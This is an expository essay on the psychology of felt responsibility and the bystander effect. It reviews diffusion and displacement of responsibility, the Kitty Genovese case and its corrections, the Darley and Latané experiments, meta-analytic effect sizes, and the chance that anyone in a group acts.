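# Experimental evidence on group size, shared roles and felt responsibility

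## What it means to feel responsible, and how it is measured

Felt responsibility is a person's own judgement of how far they should answer for an outcome. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, largely to test the common claims that people feel less responsible when others are present, when several people share a harmful act, and when someone else gives the order. These claims matter wherever an organisation relies on people to notice trouble and step in. Such people include overseers, whose job is to monitor an automated system and intervene when it errs.

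A technician alone in a control room sees a warning light come on above a cooling pump, which will burn out unless someone presses the stop button. If five technicians were in the room instead, all able to see the light and reach the button, most people would expect each of them to feel less responsible for acting than the lone technician would. Testing that expectation requires a definition of "responsible", because the word has several meanings in everyday use.

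### Cause, duty, feeling and blame

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship to distinguish four senses of responsibility, which Johnson sets out in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain has duties to his passengers (role responsibility), he causes the wreck (causal responsibility), he is sane enough to answer for his actions (capacity responsibility), and the courts hold him liable for the loss (liability responsibility). None of these is a feeling, so the captain could be responsible in all four senses without feeling responsible.

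To interpret the experiments, we need to distinguish four things, which don't quite match Hart's list. The first is being a cause of the outcome. A worn bearing is a cause of the pump burning out, and most people would say the same of a technician who could have pressed the button and did not. Someone can be a cause without being to blame, as in Johnson's example of a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. Being a cause also doesn't obviously diminish as the group grows. One press would have saved the pump, so if none of the five technicians pressed the button, each was decisive, meaning that her choice alone would have changed the outcome, given what the others did.

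Having a duty to act is a separate matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls this prospective responsibility, meaning the tasks that come with a role before anything has gone wrong. A roster might assign the pump to one named technician or to "the night shift". A cleaner who sees the light has no such duty, even though she could press the button.

Feeling responsible is the technician's own view, and it can differ from both who caused what and who was on the roster. The cleaner may feel dreadful about the pump while the technician on duty is unconcerned. Blame comes from other people, such as a manager, a court or a newspaper, usually afterwards. It can fall on all five equally or only on the most senior, whatever any of them felt. Johnson notes that under strict liability, the law can hold a company to account for harm even when the company did nothing wrong.

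Researchers can measure responsibility, causation, control and blame separately. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had participants watch over a simulated delivery drone and then rate separate statements that they were responsible for a crash, that they caused it and that they felt in control over it. Participants also answered a question about how far they were to blame, which records their own opinion of their blame rather than blame from others.

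Whether a person is morally responsible is a separate question from whether she feels responsible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name three conditions for an overseer to be morally responsible: the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over her own conduct. A technician whose stop button is disconnected fails the first condition. But if she doesn't know it is disconnected and froze when the warning light came on, she may still feel fully responsible.

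### Diffusion and displacement

Diffusion of responsibility is a drop in how responsible people feel because others share the duty or the act. The term also covers a drop in action that researchers attribute to that change in feeling. The five technicians are a clear example because they are equals, any of them could press the button, and each may feel only partly responsible for the light.

Displacement of responsibility means treating an outcome as the responsibility of whoever gave the order. Suppose the lone technician reaches for the button, the shift supervisor tells her not to press it, and the pump burns out. If she decides that the supervisor is responsible for the loss and she is not, she has displaced the responsibility. This can happen without a group of equals.

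The psychologist Albert Bandura placed both among the mechanisms of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people switch off the self-reproach that normally keeps them from doing harm. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) describe several routes to diffusion. People can divide a job so that each piece looks harmless. For example, one technician silences the alarm, a second logs the fault as routine, and a third raises the load, but no single step looks like wrecking a pump. People can also decide or act as a group, so that each member can attribute the harm to the others. These routes all involve a shared harmful act, whereas the five who merely watch the light share a duty and do nothing. Both cases are called diffusion, but it is not obvious that the same psychology explains them.

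Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, states the idea in its strongest form: "Where everyone is responsible no one really feels responsible." The definition of diffusion requires only that felt responsibility fall, so a drop from 90 to 80 on a hundred-point scale would count, as would a drop to zero. Five technicians could also each feel wholly responsible, because felt responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people must divide among themselves. Experiments are needed to show whether it falls and by how much.

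Unlike diffusion, displacement has a recipient, so researchers can ask the supervisor whether he feels the responsibility that the technician has handed him. The obvious remedies differ too. Putting one of the five in charge of the light should help against diffusion, if the theory is right, but it would do little for a technician whose supervisor has told her to leave the button alone.

Bandura separates a sense of duty towards one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, because people who carry out harmful orders are often highly conscientious. The technician who leaves the button alone may feel a strong sense of duty but no accountability. If she is asked only how responsible she felt, her answer could refer to either.

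Researchers do not keep "diffusion" and "displacement" of responsibility strictly apart. Bandura's concept of displacement includes social pressure as well as orders. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) describes responsibility as diffusing along a chain of command, where readers might expect the term "displacement". Real chains of command probably involve both. For example, a supervisor who only relays the plant manager's order can attribute responsibility to both the manager and the technician.

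### Feeling in control without feeling answerable

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, separates this experience from the facts about who did what, and also from the judgements that people form about those facts. The experience can be wrong in either direction. A pedestrian may press a crossing button that does nothing and feel that she has changed the lights, an example from Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*

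Moore also describes two levels, the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. The feeling is a faint background awareness of control that people seldom notice, and it is tied to the brain's processing of movement. The judgement is an explicit conclusion that "I did that", based on beliefs and context. If something unexpected happens when a person acts alone in a room, the feeling may be missing, but she can still conclude that she must have caused it.

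Neither level amounts to felt responsibility. If the supervisor orders the technician to press reset and the light goes out when she does, she knows that she did it. Whether she must answer for the damage that follows depends on who had the authority, what she knew and whether she could have refused. Caspar and colleagues similarly describe subordinates as people who experience authorship of an action but may feel less responsible for its outcome. Frith (2014), in *Action agency and responsibility*, also treats the feeling of being an agent as only one component of feeling responsible. Conversely, the supervisor may feel responsible for what happened to the pump despite having touched nothing.

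Some researchers do not distinguish the sense of agency from felt responsibility. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, define the sense of agency as the experience of responsibility over voluntary actions and their effects. Under that definition, a loss of agency is a loss of felt responsibility, so experiments cannot test whether the two are linked. It seems better to keep the terms separate and treat the link as a hypothesis.

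### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is behaviour, including whether a person acts, how fast, and, where the act does harm, how harshly. In the control room, a camera and a clock would be enough to measure this. The bystander effect is the behavioural finding that a person is less likely to help, or slower to help, when others are present or believed to be present. In studies of harm, researchers count or grade what participants do to someone else. Caspar and colleagues let participants order mildly painful shocks to another person for five euro cents a shock, and counted how many they ordered in 60 trials.

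Participants can also explicitly rate their degree of control or responsibility. Caspar and colleagues used a scale from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible". Ratings are the only method that addresses the feeling itself, but they have well-known weaknesses. Moore warns of demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the experimenter wants. People also have reasons to excuse themselves. Caspar (2024) points out in *How Do We Take Ownership over and Responsibility for Our Own Actions?* that people are sceptical of the defence of "only obeying orders" because the defendant wants to avoid punishment. Silver and colleagues note that people who act together may find it hard to say how much of the result they caused.

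The wording of a question also affects what it measures. Bandura and colleagues built a questionnaire on moral disengagement for Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15. For one item on diffusion of responsibility, the children marked how far they agreed that a young gang member does not deserve blame when the gang makes trouble. Their answers measure a general readiness to excuse people, not what any child felt after doing something wrong with others.

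The third kind of evidence is judged time intervals. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap. Many researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, based on temporal binding, the tendency to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter than it is. Because nobody has to mention responsibility, participants have little reason to distort their answers. However, the measure is indirect, since researchers must infer a sense of agency from the estimate and then infer felt responsibility from the sense of agency.

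The last kind of measure is brain recording. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp with very precise timing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which locate activity more precisely but follow it slowly. Researchers typically compare responses to the same event, such as seeing a victim receive a shock, when participants chose freely and when they followed orders. No known brain signal measures responsibility itself. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge the problem of reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in one part of the brain. The activity might just as well reflect attention or distress.

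Researchers cannot always gather all four kinds at once. In their scanner experiment, Caspar and colleagues had to leave 2.5 to 6 seconds between the key press and the shock to separate the brain's response to pressing from its response to the victim's pain. Such gaps are too long for the interval method, so the team collected interval estimates in a separate EEG experiment.

### From behaviour to feeling

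Suppose lone technicians nearly always press the button and technicians in groups of five often don't. We could infer from this difference in behavior that the technicians in groups felt less responsible only if we also assumed that nothing else about having four colleagues present would have kept someone who felt fully responsible from pressing it.

That premise could easily be false. A technician may expect one of the others to press, in which case pressing too would change nothing, and two people working the same controls at once might do harm. She may think a colleague knows the pump better. She may take the others' calm as a sign that the light is trivial (psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when everyone does this at once), or she may fear looking foolish in front of them (evaluation apprehension). Some of these are good reasons to wait. A technician could hold back for any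 of these reasons and still regard the pump as entirely her responsibility.

Research on harm has the same gap. Bandura and colleagues noted that earlier laboratory studies had shown harsher behaviour under certain conditions, but that the role of self-excusing thoughts in producing it had been "presumed rather than assessed". Researchers can narrow the gap by collecting ratings alongside behaviour, or by designing experiments that rule out other explanations, for instance by seating participants where they cannot see one another's faces. Ratings do not close the gap entirely, because people may understate their responsibility after a bad outcome. A technician who has just let a pump burn out, for example, has good reason to report that it wasn't really up to her.

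### Effect sizes and replication

Ratings, reaction times and shocks come in different units. To compare them, researchers use a standardised effect size, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the ordinary spread among people. The commonest is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

If lone technicians rate their responsibility at 70 out of 100 on average, those in groups of five rate theirs at 60, and the ratings in each condition have a standard deviation of 20, then d is 10/20, or 0.5. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.5, the two sets of ratings still overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen lone technician would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen group member only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

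Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, which tend to exaggerate d. With ten people in each group, a d of 0.5 becomes a g of about 0.48. In large samples the two are practically equal.

In many agency experiments, the same people go through both conditions. Researchers then often calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, rather than by the standard deviation of ratings across people. If ratings drop by 10 points on average and the individual drops have a standard deviation of 10, d is 1. Two values of d are comparable only if the researchers computed them in the same way.

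For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone pressed the button, the usual measure is the odds ratio. Odds are the number who acted divided by the number who did not. If 80 of 100 lone technicians press, their odds are 80/20, or 4. If 50 of 100 group members press, their odds are 50/50, or 1, so the odds ratio is 4. Lone technicians are then 1.6 times as likely to press (80% against 50%), not four times as likely. The odds ratio is also slightly above 4 when 98% press alone and 92% press in groups, a much smaller gap. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a researcher who divides the odds in the opposite order will report 0.25 instead of 4.

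An effect size from one experiment may be large by chance, particularly with few participants, so it matters whether others can find the effect again. A direct replication repeats a study with the same method, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) report a conceptual replication, which they call a theoretical replication, in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. An earlier experiment had paired a human leader with a human follower, who pressed a button in response to the leader's key press. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer that answered in a synthetic voice, and ran the study online.

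If a careful direct replication with enough participants finds no effect, it casts doubt on the original result. If a conceptual replication finds no effect, a defender of the idea can always blame whatever changed, in this case the computer or the move online. A successful conceptual replication, however, suggests that the idea holds beyond one laboratory set-up, while a successful direct replication shows only that the same set-up gives the same result twice.

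## Whether people help less when others are present

In the early hours of 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley attacked and killed Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that thirty-eight of her neighbours had watched for more than half an hour and that none had telephoned the police during the attack. Commentators blamed moral decay and the alienation of city life. Two New York psychologists, John Darley and Bibb Latané, suspected instead that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation, and their experiments began the research on the bystander effect.

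Much of the newspaper story was wrong. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) reviewed the trial transcripts and other legal documents. Five witnesses from the apartments overlooking the street testified. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One thought the two were standing close together and went back to bed. Another shouted from his window and frightened Moseley away. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of view. The second, fatal attack took place in a stairwell that only one known witness could have seen into. Several residents later claimed that neighbours had called the police, and a former police officer swore in an affidavit that his father had done so after the first attack.

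People made some of these claims decades later and had obvious reasons to make them. The assistant district attorney, Charles Skoller, believed that many people, perhaps more than thirty-eight, had heard the screams, although his office found only about half a dozen useful eyewitnesses. He also recalled that prosecutors kept two witnesses off the stand because their "horrible conduct" might have distracted the jury. So some neighbours probably failed to help when they could have. But nobody knows how many, or what any of them would have done as the only witness. Without that comparison, the case can't show a bystander effect.

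Manning and colleagues say that their correction of the Kitty Genovese story does not undermine the experiments. The old version appeared in all ten of the popular textbooks they examined, and Nida (2024) still repeats it in *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, describing thirty-eight neighbours who saw everything and called nobody.

### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) wanted to create an emergency in which people knew that others were listening but could not tell what they were doing. They recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, expecting to discuss the personal problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The experimenter said that the separate rooms would spare everyone embarrassment and that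 he would not be listening. Each person would speak in turn for about two minutes, with only one microphone live at a time. The other students' voices were recordings.

The first speaker, a young man, said he was finding it hard to adjust to New York. He added, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures, especially when studying hard. The other voices followed, and the participant spoke last. On his second turn, the young man began calmly, then started to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. The recording stopped 125 seconds after that turn began. A participant who wanted to help had to leave the room and find someone, and an assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor. The researchers timed how long each participant took to come out, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

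The experimenters varied how many people the participant believed could hear the seizure. Some participants had heard only the young man's voice in the first round, so they believed they were the only onlooker. Others had also heard one or four other voices.

| Believed onlookers, including the participant | Participants | Reported by the end of the fit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
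| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only onlooker eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those who believed there were five onlookers never did. A longer wait would probably not have changed this, since nobody who had failed to report the seizure within three minutes after it ended did so later.

The percentages come from very few people. In the smallest groups 11 of 13 participants helped, compared with 4 of 13 in the largest. The odds of helping were therefore 5.5 and 0.44, an odds ratio of about 12. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 2 to over 80. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a difference, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The difference between one onlooker and two was not statistically significant on the researchers'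 measure of speed, so the evidence for an effect comes mainly from the group of five.

Darley and Latané also varied who the other onlooker was. Women responded about equally fast whether the other onlooker was male or female, and men responded about as fast as women. In one version, the other onlooker said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. All the participants in this version reported the seizure, in 60 seconds on average, although his presence should have slowed them if people hand responsibility to whoever seems best able to take it. Darley and Latané reasonably reply that walking down a corridor to fetch the experimenter takes no medical skill. Only five people were in that condition, so the result is weak evidence.

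Indifference doesn't fit the results either. Tests of alienation, authoritarianism and similar traits did not predict who helped. Of sixteen individual measures, only the size of the community where the participant grew up correlated significantly with speed of helping (−0.26), and people from larger places were slower. When the experimenter fetched the participants who had stayed in their rooms, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the young man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still torn when the time ran out, and had never decided against helping.

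### No measure of felt responsibility

The abstract of the 1968 paper states that the presence of others reduced participants' "feelings of personal responsibility", but the paper reports no measure of those feelings. The social responsibility scale that participants completed measured a general trait rather than how responsible they had felt for the young man during the fit. The researchers inferred the drop in felt responsibility from the drop in reporting.

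The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a list of 15 thoughts, on which participants ticked those they had had during the seizure. Most ticked very few. Of 65 people, 26 reported that they had not known exactly what was happening, 20 that they had thought it must be some sort of fake, and 18 that they had not known what to do. The number and kind of thoughts did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers asked about the other onlookers, participants in the larger groups said they had been aware of them but that this had made no difference to what they did.

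That answer can't be right for all of them, given how much the groups differed. People often can't tell what influenced them, and these participants filled in the list after learning that the seizure was staged, when some may have been ashamed of how they had behaved. Darley and Latané also suspected that most had few coherent thoughts to report. The answers therefore don't prove that felt responsibility stayed the same, but they aren't evidence that it fell either. Asking participants to rate how responsible they felt as they left the room would have been more informative.

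The 20 people who had thought the emergency might be fake are a smaller worry. Darley and Latané judged from comments and signs of nervousness that only two participants had really disbelieved it, and they excluded both. The others may have had only a passing suspicion. Suspicion would explain the group differences only if it were more common in the larger groups, and there was no sign of that in the checklist responses.

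In their introduction, Darley and Latané list three possible reasons why people might have stayed in their rooms. Onlookers may share the responsibility for helping. They may also expect to share the blame if nobody helps. Or they may assume that somebody else is already on the way, so a second helper would be redundant or even a hindrance. Only the first explanation is about how responsible a person feels, and the experiment can't separate the three.

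Later researchers proposed other explanations. Wegner and Schaefer (1978), in *The Concentration of Responsibility*, argued that group size works through self-awareness. When there are more bystanders, each is less likely to focus attention on herself and so less likely to intervene. Stolle and Huang (2024), in *The Mere Reminder of Others*, looked for an even earlier cause, one that acts before a person has thought about duties at all. They showed 85 people photographs online and asked them to judge quickly whether each scene was dangerous, meaning that it contained a fire. Before each photograph, participants saw faces, coloured triangles or nothing.

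Stolle and Huang analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches a threshold. After seeing faces, participants accumulated evidence for the answer "dangerous" more slowly. Nobody in the photographs needed help, and the people whose faces were shown couldn't have given it, so there was no responsibility to share. Judging pictures at a keyboard is very different from leaving a room to help someone, and the study doesn't show that the same slowing occurs in real emergencies. But Stolle and Huang point to evidence of bystander effects in rats, which human norms about responsibility can hardly explain.

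### Who can see whom

Of the rival explanations, pluralistic ignorance applies only if a bystander can observe the others, because their calm misleads her. Evaluation apprehension, such as the fear of looking foolish for rushing to revive a man who is just drunk, requires that the others can observe her or find out later what she did. Diffusion of responsibility requires neither, because she only has to believe that others could act.

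The seizure experiment rules out pluralistic ignorance, since no participant knew how the others were reacting, but it does not entirely rule out evaluation apprehension. Darley and Latané describe participants as worried about overreacting, spoiling the experiment and breaking the anonymity the experimenter had stressed. A lone participant could have had the same worries, but one in a larger group risked embarrassment in front of more people.

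In another experiment by the same two researchers, people could see one another. As Nida describes it, Columbia University students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the waiting room through a vent. Within four minutes, it interfered with seeing and breathing. Of the students who waited alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who waited with two confederates whom the researchers had told to do nothing. When three real participants waited together, someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups. Since one report was enough for a group to count, the rate for each person was lower, at about 15% if the three acted independently.

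In interviews, students who had not reported the smoke explained it as steam, smog, vapour from the air conditioning or "truth gas". Pluralistic ignorance predicts such mistakes about what was happening. A student who sincerely believed the smoke was steam had nothing to feel responsible for. Students may also have dreaded making a fuss in front of two calm strangers, and diffusion of responsibility may have contributed, because any of the three could have gone for help. The smoke experiment therefore shows that the presence of others had a very strong effect, but not how much of that effect was due to diffusion.

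In a related 1969 experiment by Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a woman in the next room fall and cry out in pain. Most who were waiting alone went to help, but very few did when waiting with a stranger who ignored the noise. Someone was more likely to help when two friends waited together than when two strangers did. The number of people present doesn't explain this difference, because friends can divide responsibility just as strangers can. Friends may be better at reading each other's alarm, or less afraid of embarrassing themselves in front of each other.

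Comparing single experiments is risky because smoke, a fall and a seizure are different emergencies. Latané and Steve Nida's 1981 literature review separated studies in which bystanders could see or communicate with each other from studies in which they only knew others were present. It found stronger inhibition where people could see each other, as expected if pluralistic ignorance and evaluation apprehension add to diffusion of responsibility. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) reanalysed their data. The effect did not depend on sight, since the correlation between group size and an individual's probability of helping was −0.53 when bystanders were apart. It was −0.39 in studies where participants could see confederates or otherwise communicate with supposed bystanders, and −0.52 in those with real groups.

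Stalder also examined three studies of requests for help that students received by e-mail or over the internet, where again nobody could watch anyone else hesitate. The more recipients there were, the less likely each one was to help. (The chance that at least one of them helps is a separate matter.)

Studies of separated bystanders show that people hold back even when they can't be misled by others' calm faces, but they don't show that people who hold back feel less responsible. Latané and Nida held that only diffusion of responsibility can operate when people are apart, which would make these results strong support for it. But people who are apart can also assume that someone else has already responded, as the recipient of a mass e-mail has good reason to do.

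Solomon, Solomon and Stone (1978), in *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency*, varied how clear the emergency was. In one field study and three laboratory studies, the number of bystanders had a stronger effect when the emergency was ambiguous. That fits pluralistic ignorance well, because people rely more on others when they can't judge for themselves. It is harder to explain by divided responsibility, because a clear emergency doesn't obviously give each person a larger share, although clarity could make a small share feel more pressing.

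### How often the effect appears

Latané and Nida reviewed studies of around 6,000 people, and Barleben and O'Mahony report the main results in *Bystander Effect*. People who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. If the presence of others made no difference, we would expect about 28. Overall, about 75% of people who were alone helped, compared with less than 53% of those in groups. The count of comparisons is strong evidence that people help less in groups, but it doesn't reflect the size of the difference in each comparison.

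In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 independent effect sizes from studies of over 7,700 people, run from the 1960s to 2010. People helped less when others were present, with an average effect of g = −0.35, which is between small and medium by the usual convention. If 75% of people would help when alone, an effect of this size would mean that about 61% would help when others are present.

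To compare this with the seizure experiment, we can convert an odds ratio into an approximate d:

d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

The odds ratio of 12 between one onlooker and five converts to a d of about 1.4, four times the average that Fischer and colleagues found. The overall rates in the 1981 review give a d of roughly 0.5. These comparisons are loose because most studies had fewer than five bystanders and the emergencies differed. Still, anyone who knows only the famous experiment will expect a much larger effect than the literature as a whole supports.

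Fischer and colleagues calculated the average of −0.35 with a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. Their own findings contradict this assumption, since the effect varied with danger, the type of bystander and whether the bystanders knew each other. The average therefore describes a particular mix of studies, and its margin of error is too narrow for predicting the effect in a new setting. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between settings and estimates how much it does. If, for illustration, true effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 around an average of −0.35, the presence of others would make no difference or would increase helping in about one setting in eight.

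Publication bias is another concern, because researchers and journals may prefer results that show an effect and leave others unpublished. The 105 effect sizes come from an average of about 73 people each. With 73 people split evenly between two conditions, an observed difference has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were 0.35, only about a third of such studies would find a significant difference. If mainly those studies were published, the effect would look larger than it is.

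Publication bias seems unlikely to have created the whole effect, though. Nida notes that many of the later studies varied group size while investigating various other factors, such as the characteristics of the victim. When a study was mainly about something else, a weak result for group size would not have prevented publication. The average could be inflated, but if the true effect were zero, a great many studies that failed to find an effect would have to have gone unpublished.

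The best check on the seizure experiment's result would be a preregistered direct replication, in which researchers commit to a method and analysis before they collect the data, but none appears to have been published. Ethics may be one reason. Darley and Latané's participants all said afterwards that they thought the deception was justified, but an experiment that leaves people trembling would not easily get approval today. The evidence for the effect consists mostly of conceptual replications, which replace the seizure with other situations, such as smoke, falls and e-mails. These show that the effect also occurs outside the original New York intercom setup, but they can't establish whether the original result was unusually large by chance.

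*Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent experiment by Ryuji Oguni, Yukari Jessica Tham and Chikara Ishii. They published it as a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. The 867 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, first wrote about a time they had felt grateful, a calm time with someone else or their morning routine. Each then received ten points, worth real money, and could give five to a person who had none. They made this choice as the only potential helper, as one of three and as one of five. One gift was enough, and any more were wasted.

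Giving fell steadily as the number of potential helpers rose. Gratitude made people more generous than the neutral task did, but the fall was almost the same in all three conditions. Dolan takes the decline to show that participants judged their personal responsibility by the size of the group, but the task allows another explanation. If each of the others gives half the time, the chance that nobody else gives is one in four with two other helpers and one in sixteen with four. A participant who felt equally responsible in every case would still have good reason to keep her points when they would probably be wasted. Each participant also faced all three group sizes, which made the difference between them easy to notice.

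The origins of the bystander effect in childhood are still unclear. *Should we turn a deaf ear or take responsibility* (2026), published online in February, therefore examines how bystanders' characteristics influence five-year-olds' decisions to help.

People often help even when others are present. In Darley and Latané's five-person condition, most participants eventually reported the seizure. Lefevor, Fowers and colleagues (2017), in *To what degree do situational influences explain spontaneous helping behaviour*, combined 286 effects from experiments on many kinds of helping, with 46,705 participants. The situation affected how often people helped, as expected, but helping was still frequent under conditions meant to discourage it and far from universal under conditions meant to encourage it.

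### Dangerous emergencies

Most early experiments used emergencies that posed little danger to anyone who helped. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, suspected that the effect would weaken when the danger was greater. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes their experiment. Eighty-six participants thought they were watching a live video feed of men and women meeting for the first time. Two meetings passed without incident, but in the third the man became aggressive and then violent towards the woman. Some participants saw a huge man and others a skinny one. Half watched alone, and the other half watched with a confederate who shrugged when the trouble began and said that he or she didn't want to get involved.

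With the skinny man, 50% of those watching alone went to help, compared with 6% of those watching with the confederate. With the large man, the figures were 44% and 40%. Jarrett concludes that the bystander effect "virtually disappeared" when the danger was high.

High danger may have removed the effect of having another person present, but the small sample leaves this quite uncertain. If participants were spread about evenly, each condition had 21 or 22 people, and the true gap under high danger could differ from the observed four percentage points by nearly 30 points in either direction. The confederate also announced that they wouldn't get involved, which signalled to the participant both that inaction was acceptable and that the confederate wouldn't help. On a strict reading of diffusion, the second signal should have returned responsibility to the participant. That only 6% acted in the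 low-danger condition therefore looks more like the influence of the confederate's example than a sharing of responsibility.

The 2011 review by Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping carried a physical risk. They explain this with the arousal-cost-reward model, in which people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more aroused and so help more. If that's right, part of the ordinary effect comes from uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, as in the smoke-filled room. Fischer and colleagues also suggest that other bystanders can be welcome as physical support. Someone facing a violent man has more reason to want that support than someone reporting a seizure. Researchers can study real conflicts of this kind in street camera footage, though it is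 best suited to showing whether anyone in a crowd steps in.

In the review, the effect was also weaker when the bystanders were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants rather than passive confederates or people only virtually present. The classic experiments that used actors told to do nothing, or taped voices that never responded, may therefore overstate the effect among ordinary bystanders, who sometimes get up or say something.

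These results give mixed predictions for the five technicians watching a warning light. They know each other and can talk, which should help. But a small light above a pump is less clearly an emergency than a violent attack, and when a fault might be trivial, people look to their colleagues to decide what it means.

### When a group encourages helping

Manning and colleagues argue that the story of the thirty-eight witnesses led psychologists to see groups mainly as an obstacle to helping, and so to neglect how groups can promote it. There were early exceptions. In 1973, Darley and two colleagues found that the bystander effect did not appear when bystanders could communicate. A decade later, another team argued that it would also not appear in a group whose members had got to know each other before an emergency.

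Mark Levine, who co-wrote that critique, has studied whether a sense of belonging to the same group affects helping. Barleben and O'Mahony describe two experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2005. In the first, supporters of the football club Manchester United wrote about their love of the team and then, while walking between university buildings, saw a jogger fall and appear to hurt himself. They were more likely to help if he wore a Manchester United shirt than if he wore a plain shirt or one from Liverpool, a rival club. In the second, the researchers had supporters think of themselves as football fans in general. These supporters helped a jogger in a Liverpool shirt as readily as one in a Manchester United shirt, but tended not to help one in a plain shirt.

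Barleben and O'Mahony count this work among the conceptual replications of the 1968 study. That seems too generous, because the experiments varied the victim's shirt and not the number of onlookers. They show that shared identity affects helping, but they did not test whether it changes how the presence of other onlookers affects helping.

*The Responsive Bystander* (Levine and Simon Crowther, 2008) reports four experiments on group size and helping. In the first, participants considered a scene of street violence. Larger groups made people less willing to intervene when the other bystanders were strangers, but more willing when they were friends. Barleben and O'Mahony describe further work in the series that used footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to intervene among other women and less likely among men, while men were most willing when they were the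 only man among women. What people say they would do in a fight is weak evidence of how they would act, but a later study of actual helping found the same pattern.

If adding people always made each person feel less responsible, adding friends should have reduced willingness to help too. A defender of diffusion of responsibility could reply that friends do share the responsibility, but that something else, such as confidence that the others will back them up, outweighs this. The results are consistent with that reply. But if it is right, people can help more often while feeling less responsible, so counting helpers cannot show how responsible anyone felt.

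## Whether anyone acts, as distinct from whether each person does

A person having a seizure needs only one onlooker to fetch help. Similarly, if one press of a button is enough to save a cooling pump, the pump may be as safe with five technicians as with one, even if each of the five is less likely to press the button than a lone technician. That depends on how much each person's chance of acting falls as the group grows.

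Suppose each of n people acts with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them acts is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

because 1 − p is the chance that any one person does nothing, and the group fails only if all n do nothing.

Darley and Latané applied this formula to their seizure experiment, in which the other onlookers were recordings. With one onlooker, the young man's chance of getting help by the end of the fit was 0.85. It would have been 1 − 0.38^2, or about 0.86, with two onlookers each acting with probability 0.62, and 1 − 0.69^5, or about 0.84, with five each at 0.31. His chance of getting help hardly changed, even though each person's chance of helping fell by nearly two-thirds.

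The close match is partly luck. The 31% comes from only 13 people, and its 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 58%. Across that range, the young man's chance of getting help from five onlookers rises from about even to almost certain. So we can't tell from the experiment whether he was better off with five onlookers or with one.

It does show that the larger group was slower. Forty-five seconds after the fit began, about half of the lone onlookers had gone for help, but none of those who believed there were five onlookers had done so. A group of five such people would therefore have produced no help by then. After the first minute, the chance that someone would have helped was high for every group size. Whether the delay matters depends on the emergency. For example, if the pump burns out within 45 seconds, it is safer with one technician than with five.

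### What the assumption of independence hides

The formula assumes that people choose independently. That was reasonable for students in separate rooms, but in most real groups people influence each other or make the same mistakes. If five people each act 31% of the time but always do the same thing, the chance that someone acts is only 31%. If they take turns so that someone always acts, it is 100%. The group's chance can therefore be anywhere from 31% to 100%, even though each person acts equally often in every case.

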